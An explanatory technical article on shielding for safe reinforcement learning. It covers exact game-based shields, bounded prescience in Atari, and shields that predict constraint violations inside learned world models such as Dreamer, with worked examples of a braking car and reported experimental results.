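# Shields that use learned world models to predict constraint violations

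## What does an exact shield guarantee, and what must it be given?

Shielding is a method from reinforcement learning and formal verification for keeping an automated agent out of forbidden situations. A shield checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the environment, lets most of them through, and replaces those expected to lead to a violation. Roboticists often call the same device a safety filter. Every shield needs a way to predict what an action will lead to. An exact shield uses a correct model of the environment, and its designers can prove that no violation will occur. A learned shield uses a neural network model fitted to data. This extends shielding to environments whose rules nobody can write down, but the proof no longer follows automatically.

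An agent here is any program that acts repeatedly, such as a drone controller or a game player. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. A state describes the present situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. A constraint marks some states, or some sequences of states, as violations. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know $P$. It tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn more reward.

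Trial and error is a poor way to learn which actions are unsafe. Penalising violations helps, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even a fully trained agent acting on its best knowledge may still choose an unsafe action. Another popular approach caps the expected total cost of violations, but Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that a cap on the average doesn't rule out individual disasters. Shielding leaves the agent's objective unchanged and intervenes on its actions.

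### The exact shield

The standard form of the method in reinforcement learning comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). Its construction requires two inputs from the designer.

One input an exact shield needs is a specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". The specification is restricted to safety rules, which have the form "this bad thing never happens". Any breach of such a rule shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. For example, a 100-litre hot water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

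The other is an abstraction, which is a coarse, finite model of how the environment behaves in the respects that matter for safety. For the tank, the abstraction has an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and an outflow of 0 to 1. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent is meant to learn. An abstraction must include all safety-relevant behaviour that occurs in reality, but it may also include behaviour that never does.

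An algorithm uses these two ingredients to build a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if play ever reaches a violation. The algorithm solves the game backwards before the agent acts. It starts with the set of violating states, adds every state from which the environment can force play into that set, and repeats until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, usually written $W$. According to the review, the computation required grows linearly with the size of the game graph, which is manageable for a small abstraction but prohibitive for a realistic one with very many states.

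The tank's game has 602 states, and synthesising the shield took under a second. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the three-second rule and isn't written in the specification. An open valve might add six litres before it can be closed again.

At run time the shield only has to look up whether an action keeps the game inside $W$. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put it. It can come before the agent and list the permitted actions, or come after the agent and replace any chosen action that isn't permitted. The second arrangement works even if the agent has finished training and has no information about the shield. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield picks the highest-ranked one that is permitted. Either way the shield has to stay on after training, because an agent whose mistakes are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

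Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that everything the agent, shield and environment do together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always has at least one action to offer. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action would carry a non-zero probability of violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

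The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. For example, if the real inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but the tank's shield still forbids it. A vaguer abstraction provides safety but causes more false alarms, which are safe actions that the shield rejects.

### Why the proof works

The proof of correctness is an induction, and a short one. The winning region has two features by construction. No state in $W$ is a violation, and every state in $W$ has at least one action whose possible successors all lie in $W$ as well:

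$$\forall s \in W \;\; \exists a : \; \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W,$$

where $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that the abstraction allows after action $a$. Say the agent starts in $W$. The shield executes only actions of this kind, so the next state is in $W$ too, and so is the one after that. The agent therefore never meets a violation, however long it runs. The argument uses nothing about the agent, which can be half-trained or choosing at random.

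What it does use is the following:

- The agent starts inside the winning region. No shield can rescue a car that is already in mid-air.
- The abstraction contains every safety-relevant behaviour of the real environment.
- The shield reads the current state correctly.
- The specification marks as violations the things the designer actually wants to prevent.
- Every action passes through the shield, and only permitted ones reach the environment.

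The guarantee depends mostly on the premise that the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. Alshiekh and colleagues make this explicit by defining the game so that the agent wins any play in which the environment departs from the abstraction. They do so deliberately, because a shield can't be expected to work in a world its model excludes. In their proof, the violation state is reachable only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. So if a faulty inlet one day delivers 3 litres per second, the tank can overflow without contradicting the theorem.

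Similarly, the review points out that a shield can keep the agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the object in front of it.

The experiments in the 2017 paper are consistent with this. In two grid worlds, the shield was built from a precise model of the grid, and only the unshielded agents incurred penalties. A simulated car driving around a block never crashed with a shield, but still crashed at the end of training without one. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shielded agent broke neither of its two rules about oxygen and surfacing. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster, which is good evidence that a shield need not impair learning. The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the abstraction is wrong, because a suitable one could be written down in each case.

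### A car and a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues motivate the backward computation with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. Numbers make the point sharper. Let the car move 4 cells per step. Braking removes 1 from its speed before each move. The cliff edge lies 5 cells ahead, so the car can still stand on the fifth cell and falls on the sixth. The driver brakes at once and keeps braking:

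| Step | Speed | Cells covered so far | Cells of road left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | over the edge |

The fall is unavoidable from the start, but a check that simulates two steps finds no violation because the car is still on the last cell of road when the simulation ends.

The backward computation does find it. At speed 4, the first pass marks the states with 0, 1 or 2 cells of road left, where the car falls on its next move even if it brakes. The second pass adds 3 and 4 cells, and the third adds 5. Later passes add nothing at that speed, because 6 cells are just enough for the car to stop. In general, a car at speed $v$ covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells while braking, so the winning region consists of the states with at least that much road ahead.

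This also determines when the shield steps in. Suppose the car may either brake or hold its speed. Holding speed 4 uses 4 cells and must leave at least 6, so an exact shield permits it only with 10 or more cells of road. With only 9 cells, the shield forces the car to brake.

A shield's horizon is the number of future steps it examines. With a two-step horizon, the shield would allow the car to hold its speed with 9 cells left, because the car covers only 4 + 3 = 7 cells in those steps. One step later, the car has a speed of 4 and 5 cells left, which is the hopeless position in the table. A three-step horizon makes the same mistake, since 4 + 3 + 2 brings the car exactly onto the last cell. Four steps are enough here, because by then the car has made every move it needs to come to rest. A finite horizon works if it covers the whole manoeuvre that brings the agent to safety, so choosing one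 requires knowing how long that manoeuvre takes.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Treating the environment as an opponent can be too strict. A drone that shares airspace with other aircraft can never rule out that one of them will fly erratically, so the winning region may be empty. For such cases, the review describes a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of reaching a violation within $h$ steps after it is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The horizon is finite because, over an unlimited run, an event with even a tiny chance at each step will eventually happen.

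In the review's demonstration, a drone delivers packages among buildings while wind pushes it off course with 5% probability at each cell. The shields look 20 steps ahead. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the drone takes the long way around the buildings. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 or 0.05, it flies between them, keeping slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone does, and it learns faster and earns more reward than with $\varepsilon = 0$ or no shield.

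A shield that applies the threshold afresh at each step doesn't account for the risks the agent has already taken. In the review's example, an agent may take a risky action once and stay within a 10% limit over four steps, but the shield repeats its check at every step and permits the action each time, so the agent can exceed the limit without the shield ever rejecting anything. Goodall and Belardinelli address this by giving every step its own allowance $\varepsilon_t$ and requiring the allowances to sum to no more than $\varepsilon$. If the shield can check each allowance correctly, an inductive argument like the one above shows that the overall risk stays within bounds. Checking the allowances correctly from the first step of training requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

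### Looking only a few steps ahead

Many environments have a simulator but no abstraction. The rules of Atari games, for example, are contained in an emulator, and extracting a formal model from it is hard. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for about thirty games, from "don't lose a life" to "don't let the gun overheat", and tested well-known trained agents on them. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 held for all agents. Agents that scored well were safer on average, but no algorithm reached a 50% safety score.

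Bounded prescience shielding avoids the backward computation. Before each move, the shield runs the emulator forward up to $H$ steps and forbids any action that can't be continued into a violation-free path of that length. It then takes the remaining action that the agent ranks highest. With $n$ actions there are up to $n^H$ paths to try, so an Atari controller with 18 actions gives almost 1.9 million paths over five steps. In practice, the shield simulates the agent's own choice first and backs up to search alternatives only when the simulation hits a violation, so it usually needs little computation.

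With a horizon of five and no retraining, two agents went from failing to fully satisfying the properties that the team classed as shallow, meaning those whose violations always stem from the last 10 frames or fewer. One such property is not overheating the gun in the game Assault, which an agent can still avoid at the last frame by not firing. Results on the other properties were much worse. One agent had no safe run on 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and the other had none on 21. In Bowling, the throw that misses every pin happens hundreds of frames before the miss, which is too far ahead for a search whose computation grows exponentially with its horizon.

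Bounded prescience keeps the correct model but looks ahead only a fixed number of steps, so it can offer only bounded safety, the property that no violation occurs within those steps. Even that guarantee is conditional, because the Atari paper's definition requires a policy to pick a safe path only when one exists. When none exists, the shield hands control back to the agent's original policy and still meets the definition. For example, if the braking car is at speed 3 with 2 cells of road left, every two-step path goes over the edge, so the two-step shield hands back control and the car falls. The car reached this state because the same shield had earlier allowed it to hold its speed with 9 cells left. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) describe this weakness in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* and add the practical limitation that the simulator must be available, and fast enough, whenever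 the agent acts.

### World models and latent states

Outside games, there is often neither an abstraction nor a faithful simulator, but there may be data. A world model is learned from data and predicts what follows from an action.

The first difficulty is that an agent rarely observes the full state. A single photograph of the braking car would show how much road is left but not the car's speed, which also determines whether it can stop in time. The world model therefore makes its predictions using a latent state, a compact summary of past observations. The latent state is a list of numbers. Training determines what they represent, and in general none of them is labelled "speed".

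Most of the learned shields in this literature build on one design, the recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an agent called PlaNet, and the later Dreamer agents took it over. Its latent state has two parts. One, $h_t$, is deterministic and acts as memory. The other, $z_t$, is random and stands for whatever the past doesn't settle. In the version of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper on the third Dreamer, the parts fit together like this:

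$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{transition predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{prediction heads:}\quad & \hat r_t,\ \hat c_t,\ \hat x_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

At each step, the memory takes in the previous latent state and the last action $a_{t-1}$. The encoder then produces $z_t$ from the new observation $x_t$, such as a camera image. The transition predictor predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone, and training pulls this prediction and the encoder's output towards each other. The prediction heads are small networks that use the latent state to predict the reward $\hat r_t$ and whether the episode continues $\hat c_t$, and to reconstruct the image as $\hat x_t$. The reconstruction forces the latent state to retain what was in the image.

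Once the transition predictor is good, the model can simulate future states without new observations. At each step, it takes an action and samples the next latent state, and the resulting sequence of simulated states is called a rollout. Dreamer learns its behaviour from rollouts of 16 steps, and the 2023 paper shows the model predicting 45 video frames of a maze or a walking robot after seeing only five. Because latent states retain information from earlier steps, *Dream to Control* (2019), the first Dreamer paper, could treat them as a fully observed Markov decision process. This is convenient for shielding, whose definitions all start from such a process.

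The split into deterministic and random parts is relevant to safety. According to the PlaNet paper, a model with only deterministic transitions can't represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. A model with only random transitions has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps.

The recurrent design is no longer the only one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which uses one transformer to compress video and another to predict the compressed frames given the actions. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

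### Why give up a known model?

Shields use learned models mostly because no exact model is available. An exact shield needs somebody to know the safety-relevant dynamics in advance, and He and colleagues add that handwritten models of complicated environments pick up inaccuracies and human biases. A learned model can get its dynamics from experience, even from pixels alone. Rollouts in latent space also take little compute because the model doesn't have to generate images along the way, so PlaNet can evaluate thousands of action sequences at every step. Training the model on recordings, as in Dreamer 4, also avoids having a half-trained agent act erratically on a real robot.

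The designer still has to supply some knowledge of what counts as a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not require known dynamics, but they assume that an expert labels states as the agent visits them. Dreamer's standard heads do not predict violations, so a learned shield adds a head trained on those labels. This is the basis of the latent shielding that He and colleagues proposed.

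With a learned model, the premise that the model contains every safety-relevant behaviour of the real environment becomes an empirical claim about a neural network. The PlaNet paper lists ways such claims tend to fail: inaccurate predictions, errors that accumulate over several steps, futures the model doesn't represent, and overconfidence outside the training data. Even in a small environment with countable states, where learning the dynamics means estimating a table of probabilities, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that plugging in the best estimates introduces statistical errors that compromise the shield's guarantee. He and colleagues acknowledge that their framework loses the formal guarantees of the exact shield, and they defend it on the violations it prevents in experiments.

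## How does a shield check an action inside a learned world model?

Latent shielding, which He et al. introduced in 2021, is bounded prescience shielding with a learned world model in place of the emulator. Before each move, the shield simulates a few possible futures in the latent space of a Dreamer agent and rejects the action if too large a share of them contain a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli's later shields keep this procedure but change most of its parts, including the violation predictor and the policy used in the rollouts.

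### One decision, step by step

A program can supply the safe-or-unsafe labels that latent shielding needs at every time step. He et al. write the safety rule in a fragment of temporal logic that the program can monitor while an episode runs, so the program only has to detect the events in the rule. This is much less demanding than building an abstraction, because labelling a crash requires recognising it but not working out which actions cause it.

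The labels train the violation predictor, the extra head that classifies each latent state $(h_t, z_t)$. It trains together with the rest of the world model, whose loss function gains a fourth term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{violation}}$$

The first three terms come from Dreamer and penalise errors in the reconstructed observation, errors in the predicted reward, and disagreement between the transition predictor and the encoder. The new term penalises wrong labels, with a weight of 3 on the violation class. It also influences what the latent state retains, because the whole model is trained to reduce the total loss.

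When the task policy proposes an action $a$, the shield does the following:

1. It applies $a$ in the world model and samples the next latent state.
2. It lets the task policy choose the remaining actions, possibly with a little random noise to cover less likely choices, until the rollout is $H$ steps long.
3. It runs the violation predictor on every state in the rollout. One unsafe state makes the whole rollout unsafe.
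4. It repeats this for $N$ rollouts and rejects $a$ if the unsafe fraction exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rollout } n \text{ contains an unsafe state}\big] > \epsilon$$

After rejecting an action, the shield tries others until it finds one with a safe rollout. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action.

The shield needs several rollouts because the model's transitions are random, so the same action can be safe in one rollout and unsafe in the next. A small $N$ gives a rough estimate. In one of the two test environments, He and colleagues used 10 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, so the shield rejects an action if at least two rollouts are unsafe. It should reject an action that leads to a violation in 20% of the model's futures. But even with a perfect world model, there is a 38% chance that at most one of the ten rollouts is unsafe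 and the shield accepts the action.

Bounded prescience shielding searches for any safe continuation of an action. Latent shielding examines only continuations that the agent is likely to choose, so it needs far fewer simulations, but whether it accepts an action depends on the task policy. Suppose the braking car is at speed 4 with 10 cells of road left. An exact shield lets it hold its speed for one more step, because it can still stop in time. A latent shield with a three-step horizon rejects this action if the task policy has not yet learned to brake, because every rollout covers 12 cells and goes over the edge. The same shield accepts the action if the task policy brakes well. A reckless agent therefore gets false alarms about actions that would be safe if a good backup policy took over.

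### The gridworld and the cliff

He and colleagues tested the method in two simple environments. In Visual Grid World, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and moves to targets while avoiding red squares, either in one fixed grid or in a newly generated one. Each episode lasts 500 steps. In Cliff Driver, the agent observes a car's speed and distance from a cliff edge, and earns more reward the closer the car gets to the edge without falling. At each step, the car may repeat its previous action instead of taking the new one, with a probability of 10% in one version and 50% in the other.

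The look-ahead horizon was two steps in the gridworld and six at the cliff. The table gives averages over five training runs, and the training figures are totals for the whole run. "True simulator" refers to a bounded prescience shield.

| Environment | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Test violations per episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| | Training violations | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
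| | Test reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| Generated grids | Test violations per episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| | Training violations | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| | Test reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |
| Cliff, 10% sticking | Test violations per episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Training violations | 90.0 | 58.2 | 24.0 |
| | Test reward | 10.76 | 8.57 | 10.50 |
| Cliff, 50% sticking | Test violations per episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
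| | Training violations | 157.6 | 91.8 | 80.4 |
| | Test reward | 6.63 | 8.10 | 7.10 |

In both gridworlds, the latent shield cut test violations by a factor of about 7.5, and the agents earned more reward. This is the paper's best evidence that a shield can work from pixels without anyone writing down the rules of the environment. A shield with access to the true simulator did better, allowing no violations.

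The shielded agents' training results were less impressive than their test results. In the generated grids, they committed only 8% fewer violations during training than the unshielded agents. For anyone hoping to train a real robot this way, that reduction matters at least as much as the test results.

The gridworld is also an easy test of foresight. Its moves are deterministic and the agent can stand still, so it can avoid a red square at the last step. The cliff requires more planning, and the results there are mixed. With 10% sticking, none of these agents fell during testing, and the latent shield's agents earned about a fifth less reward than the unshielded ones, although the standard deviations are around 3 points. With 50% sticking, the latent shield had slightly fewer test violations than the shield with the true simulator, 0.18 against 0.22. He and colleagues suggest that their model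 captures randomness better, but the standard deviations are 0.84 and 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A probabilistic test of bounded safety

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) applied the idea to Atari games with DreamerV2 in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*. Later that year, they gave the design a stronger theoretical basis, implemented it with DreamerV3, and named it approximate model-based shielding.

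This shield tests a probabilistic form of bounded safety. A state passes if the agent, following its task policy, avoids all violations for the next $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\Delta$:

$$\Pr(\text{no violation within } n \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - \Delta$$

The shield estimates this probability by running $m$ rollouts that begin with the proposed action and counting the fraction that stay safe. Since the estimate can be too high by some error $\varepsilon$, the shield accepts the action only if this fraction is at least $1 - \Delta + \varepsilon$. If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, the true probability for any accepted action is at least $1 - \Delta$, as originally required. Goodall and Belardinelli derive how many rollouts and how accurate a model the shield needs to keep the error within $\varepsilon$.

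In the experiments, $\Delta$ was 0.1, $\varepsilon$ was 0.09 and $m$ was 512, so the safe fraction had to reach 0.99 and the shield rejected the action if more than 5 of the 512 rollouts contained a violation. Adding the margin makes missed violations rarer but false alarms more common. For example, an agent with a 95% chance of staying safe meets the 90% requirement, yet even with a perfect world model about 26 of its rollouts would be unsafe and the shield would almost always intervene. In the first Atari version, Goodall and Belardinelli mention the alternative of subtracting the margin and accepting anything that might meet the requirement, but they preferred to have more false alarms.

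Goodall and Belardinelli also replaced the safe-or-unsafe classifier with a cost predictor. Its training target is 0 for a safe state and a constant $C$ for a violation, with $C = 10$ in the experiments, but its output can be any number. The shield adds up the predicted costs along a rollout, discounting later ones slightly, and counts the rollout as safe if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t < \gamma^{H-1} C.$$

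The right-hand side is what a single violation on the last step would contribute, and an earlier violation would contribute more. If the predicted costs are correct, only rollouts without a violation can stay below the right-hand side.

The change is meant to handle uncertain timing. Suppose the model predicts that a laser will hit the player's ship but not exactly when, and the cost predictor gives 3 out of 10 to each of four consecutive states. A classifier that flags only scores above 5 would flag none of them. Their discounted sum is nearly 12, well above the threshold of about 9.6 for a 15-step rollout with the discount factor of 0.997 used here, so the cost test detects the hit. Small errors also add up, so a predictor that gives 0.7 to every state of a harmless 15-step rollout would produce a false alarm.

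When an action fails the test, a separate backup policy takes over, whereas the earlier latent shielding method only searched for another acceptable action. Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy inside the world model with the same algorithm as the task policy, except that it minimises predicted cost and ignores reward. A designer who already has a reliable backup policy, such as braking in a car, can use that instead.

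### Looking past the end of the rollout

A rollout of 15 steps can easily end just before a violation. The first Atari version gives the example of a robot that can see two squares ahead and steps onto a conveyor belt leading into acid. None of the squares in view is a violation, but once the robot is on the belt it can't get off. Simulating further would help if the world model were exact, but a learned model uses each predicted state as the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate and long rollouts become unreliable.

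Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this by training safety critics. A safety critic is a network that takes a latent state and estimates the total discounted cost the agent will incur from there if it keeps following its task policy. It learns by moving its estimate for each state towards the predicted cost of the next few steps plus its estimate for the state they lead to. Over many updates, the cost of falling into the acid spreads back along the conveyor belt to the square where the robot steps on. An exact shield also works backwards from danger, but it marks only states from which no action can save the agent. A safety critic also gives a high cost to states from which the current task policy leads to a violation but a better policy would avoid it.

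The shield simulates 15 steps as before and then adds the critic's value for the last state. The sum stands in for a longer rollout, and the shield compares it with the threshold for a horizon of $T = 30$ steps, about two seconds of play:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t + \min\{v_1(h_H, z_H),\, v_2(h_H, z_H)\} < \gamma^{T-1} C$$

The shield uses the smaller value from two critics, $v_1$ and $v_2$, because a single critic tends to overestimate future costs, which would make the shield too restrictive. The critics' training also treats every violation as the end of the episode. Otherwise, two violations far in the future could add up to the same cost as one within the horizon, and the shield would react to violations well beyond the horizon.

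Safety critics avoid the accumulated errors of a long rollout, but they learn from rollouts in the same world model, so they can't detect a danger that the model leaves out. Their output is also an average, which creates a problem when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose every rollout ends in a state where the agent has a 50% chance of soon committing a violation. An accurate critic gives such a state a value of about 5, half the value it gives when a violation is certain. The threshold for 30 steps is about 9.2, so all 512 rollouts count as safe, and the shield estimates a 100% chance of safety when the true figure is 50%. The 30-step test is therefore reliable only if the last simulated state largely determines whether a violation follows.

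### Results in five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million interactions each, using the safety labels that Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues had written for their shield. The comparison agents included the third version of Dreamer without a shield, and a version with a Lagrangian penalty, which adds violations to the training objective and adjusts their weight automatically. They used the same settings in all games. The emulator repeated the previous action with 25% probability to prevent agents from relying on memorised sequences.

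| Game | Main safety rule | Violations, unshielded | Violations, Lagrangian | Violations, shielded | Best score, unshielded | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Don't get hit or overheat the gun | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | Stay in bounds, clear the ball before shooting | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | Don't crash the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
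| KungFuMaster | Don't lose energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | Surface only with a diver, don't get hit or run out of oxygen | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three in every game, but the size of the reduction varied widely. In KungFuMaster, violations fell by 97%, from one every 23 steps to one every 914. In Enduro, they fell by only 21%, from one every 60 steps to one every 76. Rainbow and IQN, two well-known agents without a shield or a world model, had fewer violations in Enduro than the shielded Dreamer, with 108,000 and 129,012. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation but suggest that the third Dreamer may be less suited to this game. If so, a poor world model would have hurt both the shield and the task policy, which depend on it.

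These numbers come from a single training run per game, so it is unclear how much of any difference is luck, though the big reductions in KungFuMaster and DoubleDunk are unlikely to be noise. The effect on scores is less certain. In Seaquest, the shielded agent's best score was 30 times that of the unshielded one, but in the first Atari version, which used DreamerV2 and a stricter rule about surfacing, shielding lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040.

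The games also suit the method because getting hit or losing a life is already bad for the score. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) acknowledge that the original design implicitly assumed that the policy with the highest reward was safe. That assumption does not hold for the simulated robots they turned to next.

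### Learning about violations by committing them

Even in KungFuMaster, the shielded agent committed nearly 11,000 violations. Some of these are failures of the shield, but others are unavoidable if training starts from nothing, because the violation predictor learns from examples of violations that the agent collects itself. He and colleagues call visits to unsafe states a necessary sacrifice unless pre-training is possible. Goodall and Belardinelli concede that their method offers few guarantees early in training, when every component is still unreliable.

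Switching on the shield at once doesn't solve the problem and can make things worse. He et al. describe a violation predictor that happens to label every state unsafe at first. The shield then rejects every action the task policy proposes, so the agent hardly explores. Without new experience, the predictor isn't trained on evidence that most states are safe, and the shield keeps blocking the agent.

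Their remedy is a shield introduction schedule, which leaves the shield off at first and phases it in once the predictor's training loss levels off. In the gridworld, the agent played 10 episodes without a shield, then used it in every third episode, in every second episode from episode 20, and in every episode after episode 30. Meanwhile, the rejection threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.125. In the cliff task, the agent drove without a shield for 60 episodes, taking random actions in 50 of them.

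Over the first 100 episodes in the fixed grid, agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward than agents shielded from the start. This supports the worry about blocked exploration, but the comparison doesn't measure the violations that the schedule itself allows. An unshielded start is harmless in a gridworld but may be unacceptable on a machine that can break. Goodall and Belardinelli dropped the schedule in their Atari work and still trained successfully. Their shield hands control to a learned policy, which may keep experience coming in even when the shield rejects too many actions, but they didn't isolate the cause.

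The opposite problem appears when a shield works well. An agent that never gets near a violation gathers no data there, so its model of that region stops improving or gets worse. This mechanism is plausible, and the gridworld experiments give weak evidence for it. He and colleagues gave three agents the same starting image and ten actions and compared their world models' predictions by eye. The agent with the latent shield predicted best. The agent whose shield used the true simulator did worse, possibly because it had never entered a red square and so had difficulty representing one.

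The way these agents store experience can add to the difficulty. In the Atari experiments, the world model trained from a memory that held one million steps, while training lasted ten million. If new steps replace the oldest, as is usual, the many violations from early training are gone long before training ends. The violation predictor would then have to learn from the few violations that the shield still lets through.

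A designer can avoid some of these violations by supplying recorded data. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest training the agent on offline or expert data first, though they did not try it. Expert data alone would not be enough to train a violation predictor, because a skilled driver's recordings contain hardly any crashes. The recordings have to include failures, for example from earlier accidents, deliberate tests with cheap equipment, or a simulator. Training entirely offline is now an established option. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), for example, fits both its world model and its motion predictor to one recorded dataset.

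The designer can also state the constraint directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield for systems whose state is a short list of measurable quantities, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole it balances. The designer specifies the permitted range of each quantity, so the shield needs no labelled violations and only has to learn the dynamics. The designer also supplies a backup policy and a region in which that policy keeps the system safe. Violations still occurred early in training, until the model's uncertainty estimates were well calibrated. This approach can't be applied directly to camera images, because nobody can write down which pixel values amount to a collision, so another component would have to extract the relevant quantities first.

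Designers can choose how cautious a shield is before it has much data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield estimates a Markov decision process from the agent's experience and updates it during training. With optimistic estimates, the shield initially treats almost every action as safe, so the agent can explore freely but has little protection. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, changed the shield most. In most of the test environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations as agents whose shield had the true model. This result is better than the latent shield's in the generated grids, but the adaptive shield could estimate an explicit model of the environment instead of learning one from images.

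### What later shields changed

The experiments of 2021 and 2023 tested only simple rules about single states. RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 successor to approximate model-based shielding, keeps the third version of Dreamer but revises the rest of the design. Its rollouts start with the proposed action but continue with the backup policy instead of the task policy. This removes the false alarm for the car at speed 4 with 10 cells of road left. The shield simulates one step at constant speed followed by competent braking, and the simulated car stops in time, so the shield accepts the action however reckless the task policy is. If the backup policy is good, this test is close to that of an exact shield.

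Latent shielding gave the task policy a negative reward whenever the shield intervened, so that the policy would learn to stop proposing such actions. The Atari shields dropped this penalty, which Goodall and Belardinelli found unnecessary in 2023. By 2026 they had concluded that a task policy can get stuck on unsafe actions with high rewards if a shield that isn't fully trained lets some of them through. RECREG therefore discourages rejected actions again, by training the task policy to assign them a value of zero.

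The shield can also check rules about sequences of events. In one of RECREG's Seaquest experiments, the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. No single image shows whether it is late, but the cost predictor can still learn the rule because the latent state carries a memory of earlier steps. Training adjusts that memory to retain the information useful for predicting cost, in this case the time since the pickup.

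Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with their 2023 shield on Seaquest, this time with five training runs per agent. RECREG earned more reward than every other agent under both rules tested, and its violation rate was low. The experiment also helps interpret the earlier Seaquest result, because the unshielded Dreamer also had a low violation rate under a rule very similar to the one from 2023. Following that rule is close to playing the game well.

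Other recent work relies less on rollouts. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about agents that adapt to a new task by taking their recent experience as input. It still trains a latent transition model, but the shield uses an ensemble of cost critics to estimate how much cost will follow a proposed action, then compares that estimate with what remains of a fixed budget. The 2023 design used critics only for the steps after a rollout ended.

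## What happens after the shield rejects an action?

Rejecting an action prevents a violation only if a safe action can replace it. When the braking car is at speed 4 with 5 cells of road left, it will go over the edge whether it holds speed or brakes, so detecting the danger at that point is too late. Latent shielding takes a random action when its search finds no safe one. To be useful, a shield has to act earlier and reject any action that would leave it without a safe option on the next step.

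An exact shield does this by staying inside its winning region, but computing that region for every state in advance can take time exponential in the number of state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaced the advance computation with a simulation from the current state. The designer supplies a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the backup policy never leaves. For the car, the backup policy is to brake, and the invariant set contains every state in which the car is stopped on the road.

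### Keeping a way back

Before each move, a model predictive shield does the following:

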